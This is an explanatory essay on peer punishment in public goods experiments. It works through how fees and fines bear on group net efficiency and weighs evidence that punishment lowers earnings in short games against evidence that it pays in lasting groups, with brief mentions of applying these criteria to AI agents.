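# Does peer punishment pay? Net efficiency as a standard for judging enforcement among people and AI agents

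## How peer punishment is tested and how its net effect on earnings is calculated

Peer punishment occurs when a member of a group gives something up to make another member worse off, usually because that member has not done a fair share. Examples include strikers who shun a colleague for going in to work and drivers who shout at someone pushing into a queue for petrol. They are not appointed or paid to do this. Economists have studied the behaviour since the 1990s, followed by biologists and psychologists, mostly using one laboratory game. Members of a small group can keep money or put it into a common pot, and can then pay to take money away from one another. Some researchers now run the same game with AI agents built on language models instead of people.

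A punisher pays to reduce the target's earnings by a larger amount, and in most experiments neither sum goes to anyone else in the group. So a group whose members contribute more under the threat of punishment may still end up poorer than a group that contributes less and never punishes. The result depends on how much each act of punishment raises contributions and on the payoffs the experimenter sets.

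### One round of the game

*Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999) set the pattern for much of the later work, which commonly keeps its game and changes only the price of punishment.

Four people sit at networked computers without knowing who else is in their group. Each receives 20 tokens, and all four simultaneously decide how many to keep and how many to contribute to a shared pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and splits it equally among the four, regardless of who contributed. Each contributed token therefore returns 0.4 tokens to every member. This return, the multiplier divided by the group size, is called the marginal per capita return (MPCR). Economists call the setup a public goods game.

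If all four members keep everything, each leaves the round with 20 tokens. If all four contribute everything, each leaves with 32. But if three contribute everything and one keeps everything, the three get 24 each and the fourth gets 44. The fourth is a free-rider, someone who contributes little and shares in what the others contribute. Whatever the others do, a member who contributes a token gives up 1 and gets 0.4 back, a loss of 0.6, while the other three gain 1.2 between them. Fehr and Gächter write the general condition as a < 1 < na, where a is the MPCR and n is the number of players. A member earns more by keeping a token because a is below 1, but the group earns more if the member contributes it because na is above 1.

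In the punishment stage that follows, each member sees what each of the others contributed and may assign them punishment points. Each point costs the punisher a fee of 1 token and the target a fine of 3 tokens. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, 2008), participants simultaneously assigned between zero and ten points to each of the other members and were not told who had punished them. The instructions in such experiments tend to be deliberately neutral. In Fehr and Gächter's experiment, participants assigned "points" and contributed to a "project", and the instructions did not use the word "punishment".

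The round then ends and a new one starts with a fresh 20 tokens. The number of rounds a group plays together is its horizon. It was ten in Herrmann's experiment and thirty in the Melbourne experiment reported in *In the long-run we are all dead* (Engelmann and Nikiforakis, 2012). Some experimenters keep the same four people together throughout. Others reshuffle participants into new groups every round, so that punishers cannot expect to gain from the target's better behaviour later. Fehr and Gächter did both, in separate sessions.

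Even in groups that stay together, experimenters often make it hard to recognise anyone from one round to the next. Fehr and Gächter listed the other three contributions in random order on each screen, and Engelmann and Nikiforakis, in their standard version, gave every member a new identification number each round. This keeps members from building up reputations and largely rules out counter-punishment, which is punishing someone for having punished. Participants are paid in cash at the end (6 Australian cents a token in Melbourne), so they lose real money, though only a small amount.

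If everyone cares only about money and knows that everyone else does too, as textbook models assume, the punishment stage should change nothing. In the last round, nobody would pay a fee to punish, because there is no later round in which to earn it back. The threat of punishment is then empty, so nobody contributes in that round either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. Fehr and Gächter chose their design to make this prediction clear, so that any punishment they saw would need another explanation.

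### From one member's earnings to the group's

Engelmann and Nikiforakis write down the earnings after each stage. Put together for a single round with one punishment stage, their two formulas give:

earnings of one member = 20 − own contribution + 0.4·C − 3·(points received) − 1·(points assigned)

Here C is the total that all four members contribute. To get the group's earnings, add this line up over the four members. The endowments come to 80. The members' own contributions add up to C, which the group gives up, and the return of 0.4·C arrives four times, which makes 1.6·C. Every point that one member assigns is a point that another member receives, so if P is the total number of points, the group loses 3·P in fines and P in fees. In general, for a group of n members with an endowment of e each and a multiplier of m:

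group earnings per round = n·e + (m − 1)·C − (fee + fine)·P

In the common design, the group's earnings sum to 80 + 0.6·C − 4·P. This sum depends only on total contributions (C) and total punishment (P), not on who contributed or who was fined.

Each punishment point destroys 4 tokens, and each contributed token adds 0.6 to the group's total earnings. For punishment to leave the group no worse off, each point must lead on average to at least 4 / 0.6, or about 6.7, extra contributed tokens. In general, the break-even number is (fee + fine) / (m − 1).

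That threshold varies considerably with the parameters. With three players and an MPCR of 0.5, the multiplier is only 1.5, so each contributed token adds half a token and a punishment point must bring 8 extra contributed tokens. With three players and a multiplier of 2, which Roberts (2013) treats as typical in *When Punishment Pays*, a point must bring only 4. Engelmann and Nikiforakis had used a fine of 2 in an earlier experiment with the same multiplier of 1.6, where a point would have to bring 5. They raised the fine to 3 to match another study, which is a sensible reason but gives little indication of what punishment costs outside a laboratory. Roberts complains that experimenters widely use the 1 to 3 ratio without justifying it. Since the same behaviour can leave a group ahead in one design and behind in another, any claim that punishment "raised earnings" should be reported with the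 parameters used.

In this rule, "extra" tokens are those contributed beyond what the group would have contributed without punishment. That baseline may differ from the group's contribution in the previous round. The extra tokens can also arrive over many rounds. A free-rider who moves from 0 to 5 tokens after receiving one point, and stays there, covers the cost of that point after two rounds, but not after one. If the threat of losing tokens is enough to make members contribute in full, and nobody assigns a point, then C rises while P stays at zero and the group keeps the whole gain.

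The gain from punishment is also limited. When one member goes from contributing nothing to contributing everything, the pot grows by 20 tokens and the group's earnings by 12, which offsets three punishment points in that round. A group that would contribute 40 of its 80 tokens without punishment can gain at most 24 tokens a round from higher contributions. If its members assign more than six points in total in a round, the group earns less in that round than it would have without punishment, even if everyone contributes in full.

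This is a different calculation from the one that tells a punisher whether punishing pays. Roberts works out the second. He assumes that a punished free-rider responds by contributing more, up to the point where the extra contributions cost as much as the fine did. Punishing then pays the punisher when

fine × b / c > fee

where b is what another member gains from a contributed token and c is what the contributor loses on it. In the common design b is 0.4 and c is 0.6, so a fee of 1 brings the punisher back 2. That looks like a good bargain. But the target's response, on Roberts's assumption, amounts to 5 extra tokens (3 divided by 0.6), and the group needs 6.7. The punisher ends up 1 token ahead, the two bystanders gain 2 each, the target is down 6, and the group as a whole has lost 1. With Roberts's own parameters the response is 9 tokens against a threshold of 4, and everyone except the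 target gains by enough to make the group richer. So a group can have members who punish out of plain self-interest, and who are right about their interest, while its total earnings fall.

The formula also doesn't fit some of the best-known experiments, including the founding one by Fehr and Gächter. In their design, each point took ten percent of the target's first-stage earnings, down to a minimum of zero, and the price rose from 1 token for one point to 9 for five and 30 for ten. The amount a point destroys therefore depends on how much the target had earned. A free-rider among three full contributors has 44 tokens, so the first point takes 4.4 and costs 1, and it must raise contributions by 9 tokens to break even. In a group where nobody contributes, everyone has 20 tokens, so the first point destroys 3 in all and an increase of 5 is enough. The method is the same, but the experimenter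 has to add up the actual losses instead of multiplying the number of points by a constant.

### Efficiency and normalized efficiency

Token counts are hard to compare across games of different sizes, so researchers convert them to ratios. The usual ratio is efficiency, which is the group's earnings after all fees and fines, divided by what the group would earn if every member contributed everything in every round and nobody punished. In the common design, the best possible result is 128 tokens a round, so a group that earns 104 tokens a round has an efficiency of 104 / 128, or about 0.81.

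A group in which nobody contributes still scores well above zero on this scale, because its members keep their endowments. Its efficiency here is 80 / 128, or 0.625. The same behavior also scores differently depending on the multiplier. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two games with multipliers of 2 and 4. A group that contributes nothing has an efficiency of 0.5 in the first and 0.25 in the second. This was a practical problem for the study, because it varied fourteen features of the game at once, including group size (2 to 20 players), MPCR (0.06 to 0.7) and fees (1 to 4 coins).

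Their solution is to measure earnings from the floor up:

normalized efficiency = (group earnings − earnings with no contributions) / (earnings with full contributions − earnings with no contributions)

In any game with a multiplier above 1, a group that never punishes scores 0 if nobody contributes and 1 if everyone contributes fully. At a multiplier of exactly 1, the two reference points are equal and the score is undefined; Alsobay and colleagues dropped six such games. The score can fall below 0 when members contribute little but still punish. If nobody in the common design contributes and each member assigns one point, the group earns 64 tokens and scores −0.33. The score can also exceed 1 in games that let members pay to reward one another, since a reward may give the recipient more than it costs the giver.

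For the common design, normalized efficiency simplifies to C / 80 − P / 12. Without punishment, it equals the share of their tokens that members contribute. Each punishment point lowers it by 1/12, or about 0.08.

Suppose a group would contribute 50% without punishment. It puts 40 tokens into the pot and earns 80 + 24 = 104, for a normalized efficiency of 0.50. Now suppose punishment raises contributions to 80%, and each member assigns one point a round. The group puts 64 tokens into the pot but loses 16 to fees and fines, so it earns 80 + 38.4 − 16 = 102.4, and its normalized efficiency falls to about 0.47. The four points raised contributions by 24 tokens, or 6 per point, but each point had to raise them by about 6.7 to break even. If the members had assigned three points in total and contributed the same amount, efficiency would have risen to 0.55, but a chart of contributions would look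 the same.

### What the result depends on

Researchers judge whether punishment raised or lowered net efficiency by comparing group earnings after fees and fines with earnings in a situation they choose, almost always the same game without punishment. Engelmann and Nikiforakis call their no-punishment treatment a benchmark, and Alsobay and colleagues paired every punishment game with an otherwise identical game. This is the right comparison for measuring what punishment does. It is less obviously right for deciding whether to use punishment, because a group that can introduce punishment can often introduce something else. For example, if letting members talk before contributing would bring the group described above to a score of 0.70 without fines, then punishment, with a score of 0.55, would be better than doing nothing but worse than talking.

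The conditions being compared can also differ in more than whether punishment is available. In Fehr and Gächter's experiment, members saw every individual contribution when punishment was available, but only the group's total when it was not. Fehr and Gächter argued from other experiments that this difference would, if anything, make the effect of punishment on contributions look slightly too small.

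The net effect also depends on which rounds are counted. A hypothetical group would earn 104 tokens a round without punishment. With punishment, its members contribute 48 tokens and assign six punishment points in each of the first five rounds, which leaves them with 84.8 tokens a round. From the sixth round on, they contribute 72 tokens and assign only one point, which leaves them with 119.2. Compared with what they would have earned without punishment, they are 20 tokens behind after ten rounds and 56 ahead after fifteen. Counting only rounds six to ten would show a gain of 15.2 tokens a round, which is correct for those rounds, but by round ten the group has not yet earned back its early losses.

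Total earnings over all rounds show whether punishment paid for the participants. Later rounds are better evidence of what a settled group can earn, provided that the pattern holds. Engelmann and Nikiforakis report earnings for the whole experiment, for each half and for blocks of five rounds, so readers can assess both. They exclude the starting capital given to cover losses from punishment, which was 25 tokens per person in the standard version and zero in the benchmark. Counting it would have inflated earnings in the standard version relative to the benchmark.

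Who receives the fines matters even more. In the common design the experimenter keeps them. If another member of the group received them instead, each point would reduce the group's total earnings only by the fee. The break-even requirement would fall from 6.7 extra tokens to 1.7. With the same contributions and the same four points, the group in the worked example would earn 114.4 tokens and score 0.72, a clear success. *Egoistic punishment outcompetes altruistic punishment in the spatial public goods game* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2021) models a similar arrangement, in which punishers pay a cost to take back the payoffs they had lost to free-riders. Both arrangements are plausible in real groups, since a brawl destroys value and a compensation payment transfers it. But behaviour would probably change if members received the fines, because a member who pays 1 token and collects 3 has a reason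 to fine people whatever they contributed.

### Whom the punishment hits

Each punishment point reduces the group's total earnings in a single round by 4 tokens, no matter who receives it. Researchers still keep close track of who is punished, because fining a free-rider and fining a generous member give people very different reasons to contribute.

Antisocial punishment, the standard term from Herrmann, is the punishment of someone who contributed as much as the punisher or more. The comparison is with the punisher's own contribution, not the group's average. If a member who gave 5 tokens punishes one who gave 4, while the other two gave 20 each, this counts as ordinary punishment of free riding. If two members both gave nothing and one punishes the other, it counts as antisocial. The definition doesn't depend on motive, so antisocial punishment can be revenge for an earlier fine or an attempt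 to push a decent contributor towards giving everything, a possibility Herrmann mentions.

People disagree about which of two criteria for good enforcement should apply to an AI agent. Punishment is good enforcement under the welfare criterion if it raises the group's net earnings, and under the target criterion if it falls on those who broke the cooperative norm. The target criterion is limited to cooperative norms because groups also enforce norms that do them no good; *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* gives norms of sexual purity as an example.

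The two criteria often agree, but they can disagree. If all four points in the worked example land on the lowest contributor, the punishment meets the target criterion, but the group is still 1.6 tokens poorer. Antisocial punishment, such as a member who gave 8 tokens spending a point on one who gave 10, can also leave the group richer. If the target gives 20 in the next round and the others' contributions stay the same, the group gains 6 tokens from the extra ten contributed and loses 4 from the punishment, for a net gain of 2.

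## The case that punishment costs groups more than it gains them

Most critics of peer punishment accept that it raises contributions, but they object that the gain often disappears once fees and fines are subtracted. Members have little reason to believe a threat of punishment until someone has paid to punish, so the group has to spend first, and it can spend more than it later gains.

Dreber, Rand and colleagues, in *Winners Don't Punish* (2008), sorted eight earlier studies by how punishment affected average payoffs. Punishment lowered payoffs in four, made no significant difference in three and raised them in one. The four include Fehr and Gächter's follow-up experiment of 2002, which would count as a success if judged by contributions alone, because cooperation flourished with punishment and broke down without it. Alsobay and colleagues also found a loss on average. Kamei and Tabero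 (2025), in *Motivations behind Peer-to-Peer (Counter-)Punishment in Public Goods Games*, treat it as well known that efficiency often fails to improve when members can punish back.

A tally like this is weaker evidence than it looks, since the experiments differ in length and in the price of punishment. The one positive result came from Nikiforakis and Normann, who compared several ratios of fine to fee. Yet Engelmann and Nikiforakis cite a later version of the same work as an example of lower earnings. Both descriptions can be right if the effect on earnings changed with the fine. Engelmann and Nikiforakis also cite Fehr and Gächter's founding experiment as an example of lower earnings, but its round-by-round results are more mixed.

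### Contributions and earnings in the founding experiment

Fehr and Gächter had 112 students play ten rounds with punishment and ten without, in either fixed or reshuffled groups.

| | Same group throughout | New group every round |
|---|---|---|
| Average contribution without punishment (of 20 tokens) | 7.5 | 3.7 |
| Average contribution with punishment | 17.0 | 11.5 |
| Round 10 contribution without punishment | 3.2 | 1.9 |
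| Round 10 contribution with punishment | 18.2 | 12.3 |
| Effect of punishment on earnings, round 1 | about −40% | about −40% |
| First round in which punishment raised earnings | 4 | 9 |
| Effect of punishment on earnings, round 10 | about +20% | about +10% |

Contributions rose in all ten of the fixed groups, and in five of them every member contributed everything in the last round. Earnings took much longer to recover. In the reshuffled groups, they were no higher than without punishment until round 9. The loss in round 1 alone exceeded the combined gains of the last two rounds, so over all ten rounds those participants must have earned less than they would have without punishment. It is harder to tell whether the fixed groups earned more overall, because they lost in the first three rounds and gained in the next seven. Fehr and Gächter's significance test covers rounds 8 to 10, when the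 fixed groups earned more with punishment.

Even the late gains were much smaller than the increase in contributions would suggest. In the last round, members of fixed groups contributed 15 tokens more with punishment than without. Each of those tokens adds 0.6 to the group's earnings, so earnings before fees and fines were about 41% higher. Fees and fines reduced that gain to about 20%. By the same calculation, they reduced the reshuffled groups' gain from about 30% to about 10%.

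In the early rounds, groups lost tokens by punishing low contributors heavily. In fixed groups, members who contributed at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received an average of 6.8 punishment points. Suppose three members contribute 18 tokens each and the fourth contributes nothing. The free-rider has 41.6 tokens before punishment. If two of the others assign two points each and the third assigns three, the free-rider loses 29 tokens and the punishers pay 8, so the group loses 37 tokens in one round. If the free-rider then contributes 18 tokens every round, the group gains 10.8 tokens a round and needs four rounds to recover the loss.

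Most punished members improved by less than that. In the fixed groups, 89% of punished members who had not contributed all their tokens raised their contribution in the next round. The average increase was 4.6 tokens, worth only 2.8 tokens a round to the group.

Punishment in the fixed groups fell mostly on free-riders, as the target criterion requires, so poor targeting was not the main problem either. Members received about 0.4 more punishment points for each token they contributed below the others' average, while contributing above the average had no significant effect on the points they received. Punishment can therefore meet the target criterion and still leave the group with 40% less than it would have earned without punishment.

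Critics can also draw on Fehr and Gächter's explanation that people punish free-riders out of anger, because angry people have no particular reason to stop at the point where the group breaks even. Fehr and Gächter asked 33 other people to imagine meeting a free-rider who had contributed 2 francs. On a scale from 1 to 7, their anger averaged 5.7 when the rest of the group had contributed 14, 16 and 18 francs, and 3.8 when the rest had contributed only 3, 5 and 7. In two further sessions nobody met the same person twice, and members still punished free-riders heavily, even in the last round.

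Fehr and Gächter interpret the early losses as necessary to make the threat of punishment believable. If they are right, ten rounds may be too few for the gains to exceed the losses, which is the main reply from those who think punishment benefits groups overall. But even then, groups lose at first, and those that break up early never make up the loss.

### Changing the fee and the fine

If punishment wastes money because its price is wrong, changing the price should fix it. Egas and Riedl (2008) tested this in *The economics of altruistic punishment and the maintenance of cooperation*, with participants from well beyond the usual student population. Bond (2019) reanalysed their data and describes the set-up in *Low-cost, high-impact altruistic punishment promotes cooperation cascades in human social networks*. Participants played six rounds in groups of three, never meeting the same person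 twice. Each had 20 units a round, and the experimenter multiplied the pot by 1.5. In one version nobody could punish. The other four covered each combination of a fee of 1 or 3 units for the punisher and a fine of 1 or 3 units for the person punished.

Contributions were significantly higher in only one version, with the usual fee of 1 and fine of 3. But Egas and Riedl report that payoffs were also lowest in this version, because punishment reduced earnings by more than the extra cooperation raised them. This is the critics' strongest evidence against punishment.

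A likely reason is that participants responded to the price of punishing. Egas and Riedl found that the ratio of fee to fine strongly affected how much people punished. When a small fee imposes a large fine, someone who wants to hurt a free-rider gets more for their money, so people punish more. They weigh what they pay against what the target loses, and don't necessarily consider the group's earnings.

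The game's payoffs also made it difficult for punishment to produce a net gain quickly. Each contributed unit costs its contributor 0.5 and adds 0.5 to the group's total. Roberts assumes that a fined free-rider gives up as much in extra contributions as the fine took. Under that assumption, a fine of 3 produces 6 extra units, which add 3 to the group's total. After one round, the group has recovered the fine but not the fee. The same is true for any combination of fee and fine, both in this game and in the common four-player game.

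Punishment can do better only if the target keeps contributing more in later rounds, or if seeing punishment keeps other members contributing. Both were possible to some extent in Egas and Riedl's experiment, although other people would have received the benefits. Bond found that contributions spread between groups. With a fee of 1 and a fine of 3, each extra unit contributed by someone three steps away in the chain of past group members was associated with 0.08 extra units from a participant three rounds later. Payoffs averaged over all participants already include any benefit of this kind. It did not make up for the losses from punishment within six rounds, though it could have grown if the game had continued.

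Heavier fines do not reliably solve the problem either. In *If Cooperation Is Likely Punish Mildly*, Jiang, Perc and Szolnoki (2013) compared severe and mild punishment in a snowdrift game, where two people each hope the other will do a shared job but would rather do it alone than leave it undone. Severe punishment was not necessarily more effective, even when it cost the punisher no more, and it had an advantage only where people were very unlikely to cooperate without sanctions. Where people would mostly cooperate anyway, a large fine destroys a lot of money and can add few contributions.

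### Punishment between two players

Dreber and colleagues studied the question in pairs rather than groups. Their 104 participants, from colleges and universities around Boston, played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Cooperating cost a player 1 unit, worth 10 cents, and gave the other player 2 units in one version and 3 in another. Defecting gave a player 1 unit and took 1 from the other.

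In two of the four sessions, players could also punish, which cost them 1 unit and took 4 from the other player. They chose between cooperating, defecting and punishing in a single decision each round, so anyone who punished could not also cooperate or defect. After every round there was a three-in-four chance of another with the same partner. When an interaction ended, the computer matched everyone with someone new. On average a participant had 24 interactions and played 79 rounds.

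Allowing punishment raised cooperation sharply but did not significantly change average payoffs. A small calculation shows why. Each cooperative move adds 1 unit to the pair's joint earnings when the benefit is 2, and 2 units when it is 3. A defection only moves 1 unit from one player to the other. A punishing move destroys 5 units. The last column of the table applies these values to the shares of moves that Dreber and colleagues report.

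| Version | Cooperative moves | Punishing moves | Payoff per player per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit of 2, no punishment | 21.2% | none | 0.21 |
| Benefit of 2, with punishment | 52.4% | 7.6% | 0.14 |
| Benefit of 3, no punishment | 43.0% | none | 0.86 |
| Benefit of 3, with punishment | 59.7% | 5.8% | 0.90 |

With a benefit of 2, a punishing move had to produce five extra cooperative moves to offset the losses it caused, and it produced about four. With a benefit of 3, it had to produce two and a half, and it produced almost three. In both versions, players punished in fewer than one move in twelve, yet this cancelled most or all of the gain from a large rise in cooperation.

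Dreber and colleagues conclude that punishment has no benefit for the group, which is a stronger claim than their comparison supports. They ran one session for each condition, with 22 to 30 people playing one another, so a session that happened to start badly could account for part of any difference. Finding no significant difference in samples this small doesn't show that the true difference is zero. The experiment does show that cooperation can more than double while average earnings hardly change.

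In the two sessions that allowed punishment, players who punished more often earned less. Each additional punishing move was associated with earning 0.042 units less per round when the benefit was 2, and 0.029 less when it was 3. When the benefit was 2, none of the five highest earners ever punished. Earnings were not significantly related to how often a player cooperated or defected. Players who punished at least once cooperated about as often as those who never did, so the punishers weren't simply generous people whom others had exploited.

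### Whether punishing caused the losses

The study's title suggests that punishing made people lose, but bad luck with partners could also explain the result. Someone who meets many defectors earns less and has more occasions to punish, so low earnings and frequent punishment would go together even if punishing were harmless.

Dreber and colleagues considered this and ran a different test, calculating how likely each player was to punish immediately after a partner had defected rather than counting punishing moves. Players who were more likely to do so earned less in both versions. High earners tended to answer defection with defection, as in tit for tat, where a player copies the partner's last move. Players who made more punishing moves also tended to earn less in the last quarter of the interactions, so inexperience doesn't explain the pattern.

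This test accounts for how many defections a player met, but not for whether the same partners kept defecting. A player who punishes only stubborn defectors and happens to meet several will both punish at a high rate and earn little. To separate the two explanations, Dreber and colleagues would have had to randomly assign who could punish within a session or how a given partner behaved, and they did neither.

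Still, some of the loss comes directly from punishing. A player who answers a defection by punishing pays 1 unit, whereas one who defects gains 1, so punishing rather than defecting immediately costs the player 2 units. Spread over 79 rounds, that is about 0.025 units a round. This cost accounts for more than half of the relation when the benefit was 2 and for most of it when the benefit was 3. The rest may come from unlucky pairings or from how partners responded. Some partners punished back, and in one such exchange the two players finished at −20 and −14 units.

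Punishing may make the punisher poorer without making the group poorer. Roberts points out that punishment resembles a contribution to a common pot, because the punisher pays and everyone gains if the target starts to cooperate. In Dreber's sessions, players constantly met one another's former partners, so those who never punished could profit from better behaviour that others had paid to bring about. If they did, we would expect the highest earners not to punish, and that would tell us little about whether everyone would be richer if nobody punished. The comparison between sessions is better evidence on that question, and it shows no clear gain or loss.

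Another difficulty is that punishment is less necessary in two-player games, because a player can already retaliate by refusing to cooperate. When the benefit of cooperation is 2 units, switching from cooperation to defection leaves the partner 3 units worse off and saves the player who switches 2. Punishing instead of defecting takes another 3 units from the partner and costs the punisher another 2. So although punishment nominally cost 1 unit to remove 4, someone who would otherwise have defected effectively paid 2 units to remove 3, which is a poor ratio by the standards of these experiments.

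Refusing to cooperate is a much blunter response in a group than in a pair. A member of the common four-player game who stops contributing 20 tokens takes 8 tokens from each of the other three, including those who contributed everything. They may then stop contributing as well. Roberts says this is why reciprocity breaks down among more than two players, and Fehr and Gächter similarly note that members of their groups without punishment could respond to free-riders only by joining them. A fine of 8 tokens on the free-rider alone would cost less than 3 tokens in fees at the usual price. Punishment can therefore single out a free-rider in a group, an advantage it doesn't have in a pair, so the result from Boston shouldn't settle the question for groups.

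Dreber and colleagues reasonably defend their design on the grounds that most people deal repeatedly with people they know, and that someone who is punished can usually retaliate, an option many earlier experiments had ruled out. They also accept that punishment might raise average payoffs in longer experiments or with particular payoffs.

Their finding that punishment raises cooperation may not hold elsewhere either. Wu and colleagues (2009) ran similar two-player games with university students in Beijing, and cooperation stayed the same or fell when players could punish. Punishing destroys earnings in these games and only extra cooperation can replace them, so this result means a loss for the players as a whole. Wu and colleagues suggested that cultural attitudes explained the difference from Boston, but comparing two student samples can't separate culture from other differences between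 the cities.

### Getting the cooperation without the fines

The critics' case is stronger when a group has another way to encourage contributions. Rand and colleagues (2009), in *Positive Interactions Promote Public Cooperation*, compared punishment with rewards in public goods games where members could recognise one another from round to round. Rewards kept contributions as high as punishment did and led to higher total earnings. When members could do both, rewarding was associated with higher contributions and payoffs, while punishing had no effect on contributions and lowered payoffs.

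Part of that advantage comes from the rewards themselves. In the game they used, a reward gave the recipient more than it cost the giver, so two members who rewarded each other every round would both get richer even if they contributed nothing to the pot. Higher total earnings therefore combine the extra contributions with the profit from exchanging rewards. A fairer test for a real group would be whether its members can give one another anything worth more to the recipient than to the giver, as help and information often are. Cash is not, so a group that can only pass money around would gain from rewards only through higher contributions.

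Concern for reputation avoids this complication, because it can motivate people without anyone transferring or destroying money. *Social image concerns promote cooperation more than altruistic punishment* (Grimalda, Pondorfer and Tracer, 2016) compared reputation with punishment in a foraging society. Participants could punish non-cooperators, build a positive social image, or do both. All three arrangements raised cooperation, but only social image alone raised average gains significantly. Gains were lower when punishment was added than with social image alone. For groups whose members can see and remember what others do, comparing punishment with reputation is a harder test of punishment than the usual comparison with a group that can do nothing.

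## The case that punishment pays when groups stay together

Defenders of peer punishment treat early losses as an investment, based on Fehr and Gächter's view that those losses make the threat believable. Once everyone contributes, hardly anyone is left to punish, so most of the group's spending on fees and fines is over within a few rounds, while the extra contributions continue for as long as the group stays together. If this is right, a ten-round experiment counts nearly all of the cost and only a small part of the return. For example, the hypothetical group that was 20 tokens behind after ten rounds would be 588 tokens ahead after fifty if it carried on as before.

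For the same reason, threatening fines can cost a group less than offering rewards. The group has to keep paying rewards as long as members contribute, but it pays for fines only when somebody free-rides. Sigmund (2007) expected punishment to become rare once most players cooperated, and ideally to remain only as a threat.

### Ten rounds against fifty

Gächter, Renner and Sefton tested whether punishment pays when groups stay together in *The Long-Run Benefits of Punishment* (2008). They put 207 people into 69 groups of three and told them that their group would stay the same throughout. Some groups played ten rounds and others fifty, with or without punishment. Each member received 20 tokens a round, and each token contributed returned 0.5 tokens to every member (an MPCR of 0.5). A punishment point cost the punisher 1 token and the target 3. Before any punishment, a member earned 20 tokens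 in a round if nobody contributed and 30 if everyone contributed everything (Live Science, *Threat of Punishment Works, Study Suggests*, 2008).

The first two rows of the table show the differences between groups with and without punishment reported in *Why punishment is worth it in the end* (Yong, 2008). If those differences are averages over all rounds, the other rows follow from the payoffs. Each extra token contributed adds 0.5 to the group's earnings, and each punishment point subtracts 4.

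| Effect of punishment, per member per round | 10-round games | 50-round games |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions | +3.6 | +9.6 |
| Earnings after fees and fines | −4.7 | about +3 |
| Earnings before fees and fines (calculated) | +1.8 | +4.8 |
| Lost to fees and fines (calculated) | 6.5 | about 1.8 |
| Punishment points assigned (calculated) | 1.6 | about 0.45 |

Since 10 tokens separate no contribution from full contribution, punishment lowered normalized efficiency by 0.47 in the short games and raised it by about 0.3 in the long ones. Higher contributions explain only part of this reversal, because members of the long games also punished less than a third as often as members of the short games, by this calculation. To break even, punishment had to raise contributions by 8 tokens for each punishment point assigned. Contributions rose by about 2 tokens per point in the short games and about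 21 in the long ones. This is roughly what we'd expect if most of the extra contributions came from the threat of punishment.

According to Yong, players in the long games contributed more, punished less and earned more in the first ten rounds than players whose game would end after round ten. Knowing that the group would last seems to have made the early loss smaller, so the gain did not come only from having more rounds to recover it.

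The incentives of both free-riders and punishers could plausibly explain this. A free-rider who expects fifty rounds faces many more possible fines than one who expects ten. A punisher who gets another member to contribute 5 more tokens a round receives 2.5 tokens back each round, which adds up to 25 over ten rounds and 125 over fifty. If people respond to these differences, a ten-round experiment is a poor guide even to the first ten rounds of a lasting group.

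Average earnings fell sharply in round 50, the last round. Some players took the chance to free-ride, and others punished without fear of later consequences. In standard economic theory, players would have stopped punishing in that round. *The benefits of punishment* (2008), the University of Nottingham's account of the experiment, quotes Sefton's view that people were punishing for an emotional reason. Their willingness to punish even in the last round probably helps make the threat believable in earlier rounds. It also lowers earnings in the last round, because free-riders who expect to escape fines are sometimes fined.

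Gächter thinks a fixed final round has little in common with real relationships, which seldom end on a date known in advance. The drop also matters little for the total. Even if punishment had cost each member 20 tokens in round 50, that would have cancelled only about seven rounds of gains. Such a drop would matter much more to a team that forms for a short project with a known deadline. The Nottingham economists likewise suggest that people who often work together can benefit from being able to monitor one another, but that people who work together only occasionally cannot.

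More recent evidence also shows earnings recovering with time. *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment* compares fines with public and private disapproval over forty rounds. Groups that could fine one another earned less in the early rounds than groups that could only express disapproval. Earnings then rose steadily in the groups with fines, stayed flat with private disapproval, and fell with public disapproval. This suggests that fines kept some effect that disapproval lacked, though it doesn't prove that the groups with fines made up all their early losses.

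Rockenbach and Wolff (2019) report in *The Dose Does it* that some researchers think the design of the Nottingham experiment removed the problem of retaliation, which Engelmann and Nikiforakis reintroduced in their thirty-round version. Alsobay and colleagues found that longer games helped only when members could communicate.

A group without fines may also have better options than the silent baseline. In *On the long-run efficacy of punishments and recommendations*, Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit (2017) found that a simple message appealing to players' goodwill could sustain high cooperation over many rounds without punishment.

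### Why evolutionary theorists needed punishment to pay

Evolutionary theorists had a separate reason to care whether punishment pays in the end. If punishing is like contributing to a common pot, as Roberts points out, members who contribute but leave the punishing to others earn more than the punishers. Punishers should then gradually disappear if people copy the highest earners in their own group, or if the highest earners have more children.

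*Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas* (Gürerk, 2007) describes a theory of cultural selection, developed by Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, in which competition between groups sustains punishment. Punishers discourage free riding, so their group earns more than groups without punishers. Outsiders notice this, move in and copy what most members do, which includes punishing. The punishers' disadvantage within the group also shrinks, because there is little to punish when nearly everyone cooperates. A weak tendency to conform is then enough to keep members punishing.

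All of this depends on groups with punishers being richer. If punishment lowers average earnings, punishers do worse than their fellow members and their groups do worse than other groups, so neither kind of competition favours them. The short experiments seemed to show that punishment does lower earnings, and Gächter, Renner and Sefton presented their fifty-round result as an answer. Their result removes the contradiction for groups that last, but it can't show that early human groups were stable enough for punishment to pay, or that their punishers had as little to fear as volunteers at a computer.

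In *An evolutionary perspective on the long-term efficiency of costly punishment*, Frey and Rusch (2012) argue from theory that lasting partnerships backed by a threat should do better than those in which anyone can defect without consequence. They also cite fieldwork on hunter-gatherers and on communities that manage a shared resource, such as a fishery or a pasture. They say this evidence, together with public goods experiments, shows that punishment becomes much more efficient over time, and that most ten-round games end too early for this change to appear.

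The fieldwork is valuable because the relationships are real and can last for decades, but unlike the experiments, it rarely shows what the same community would have earned without sanctions. Communities that broke up over feuds are also less likely to be there when a researcher arrives, so studying the survivors may make punishment look more successful than it was.

The punishment that fieldworkers see may also differ from the laboratory kind. Rockenbach and Wolff describe a dispute over whether informal punishment mattered in the societies most like those of our evolutionary past. Guala doubted that it did, while others cited evidence such as Mathew and Boyd's work on the Turkana, nomadic herders in northwest Kenya. Yet both sides agreed that people in societies without formal leaders don't typically punish one another without coordinating. If members first agree on who has done wrong and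 how to punish them, the success of their sanctions is weaker evidence about a game in which three strangers assign points without consulting one another.

### When people can choose a group that punishes

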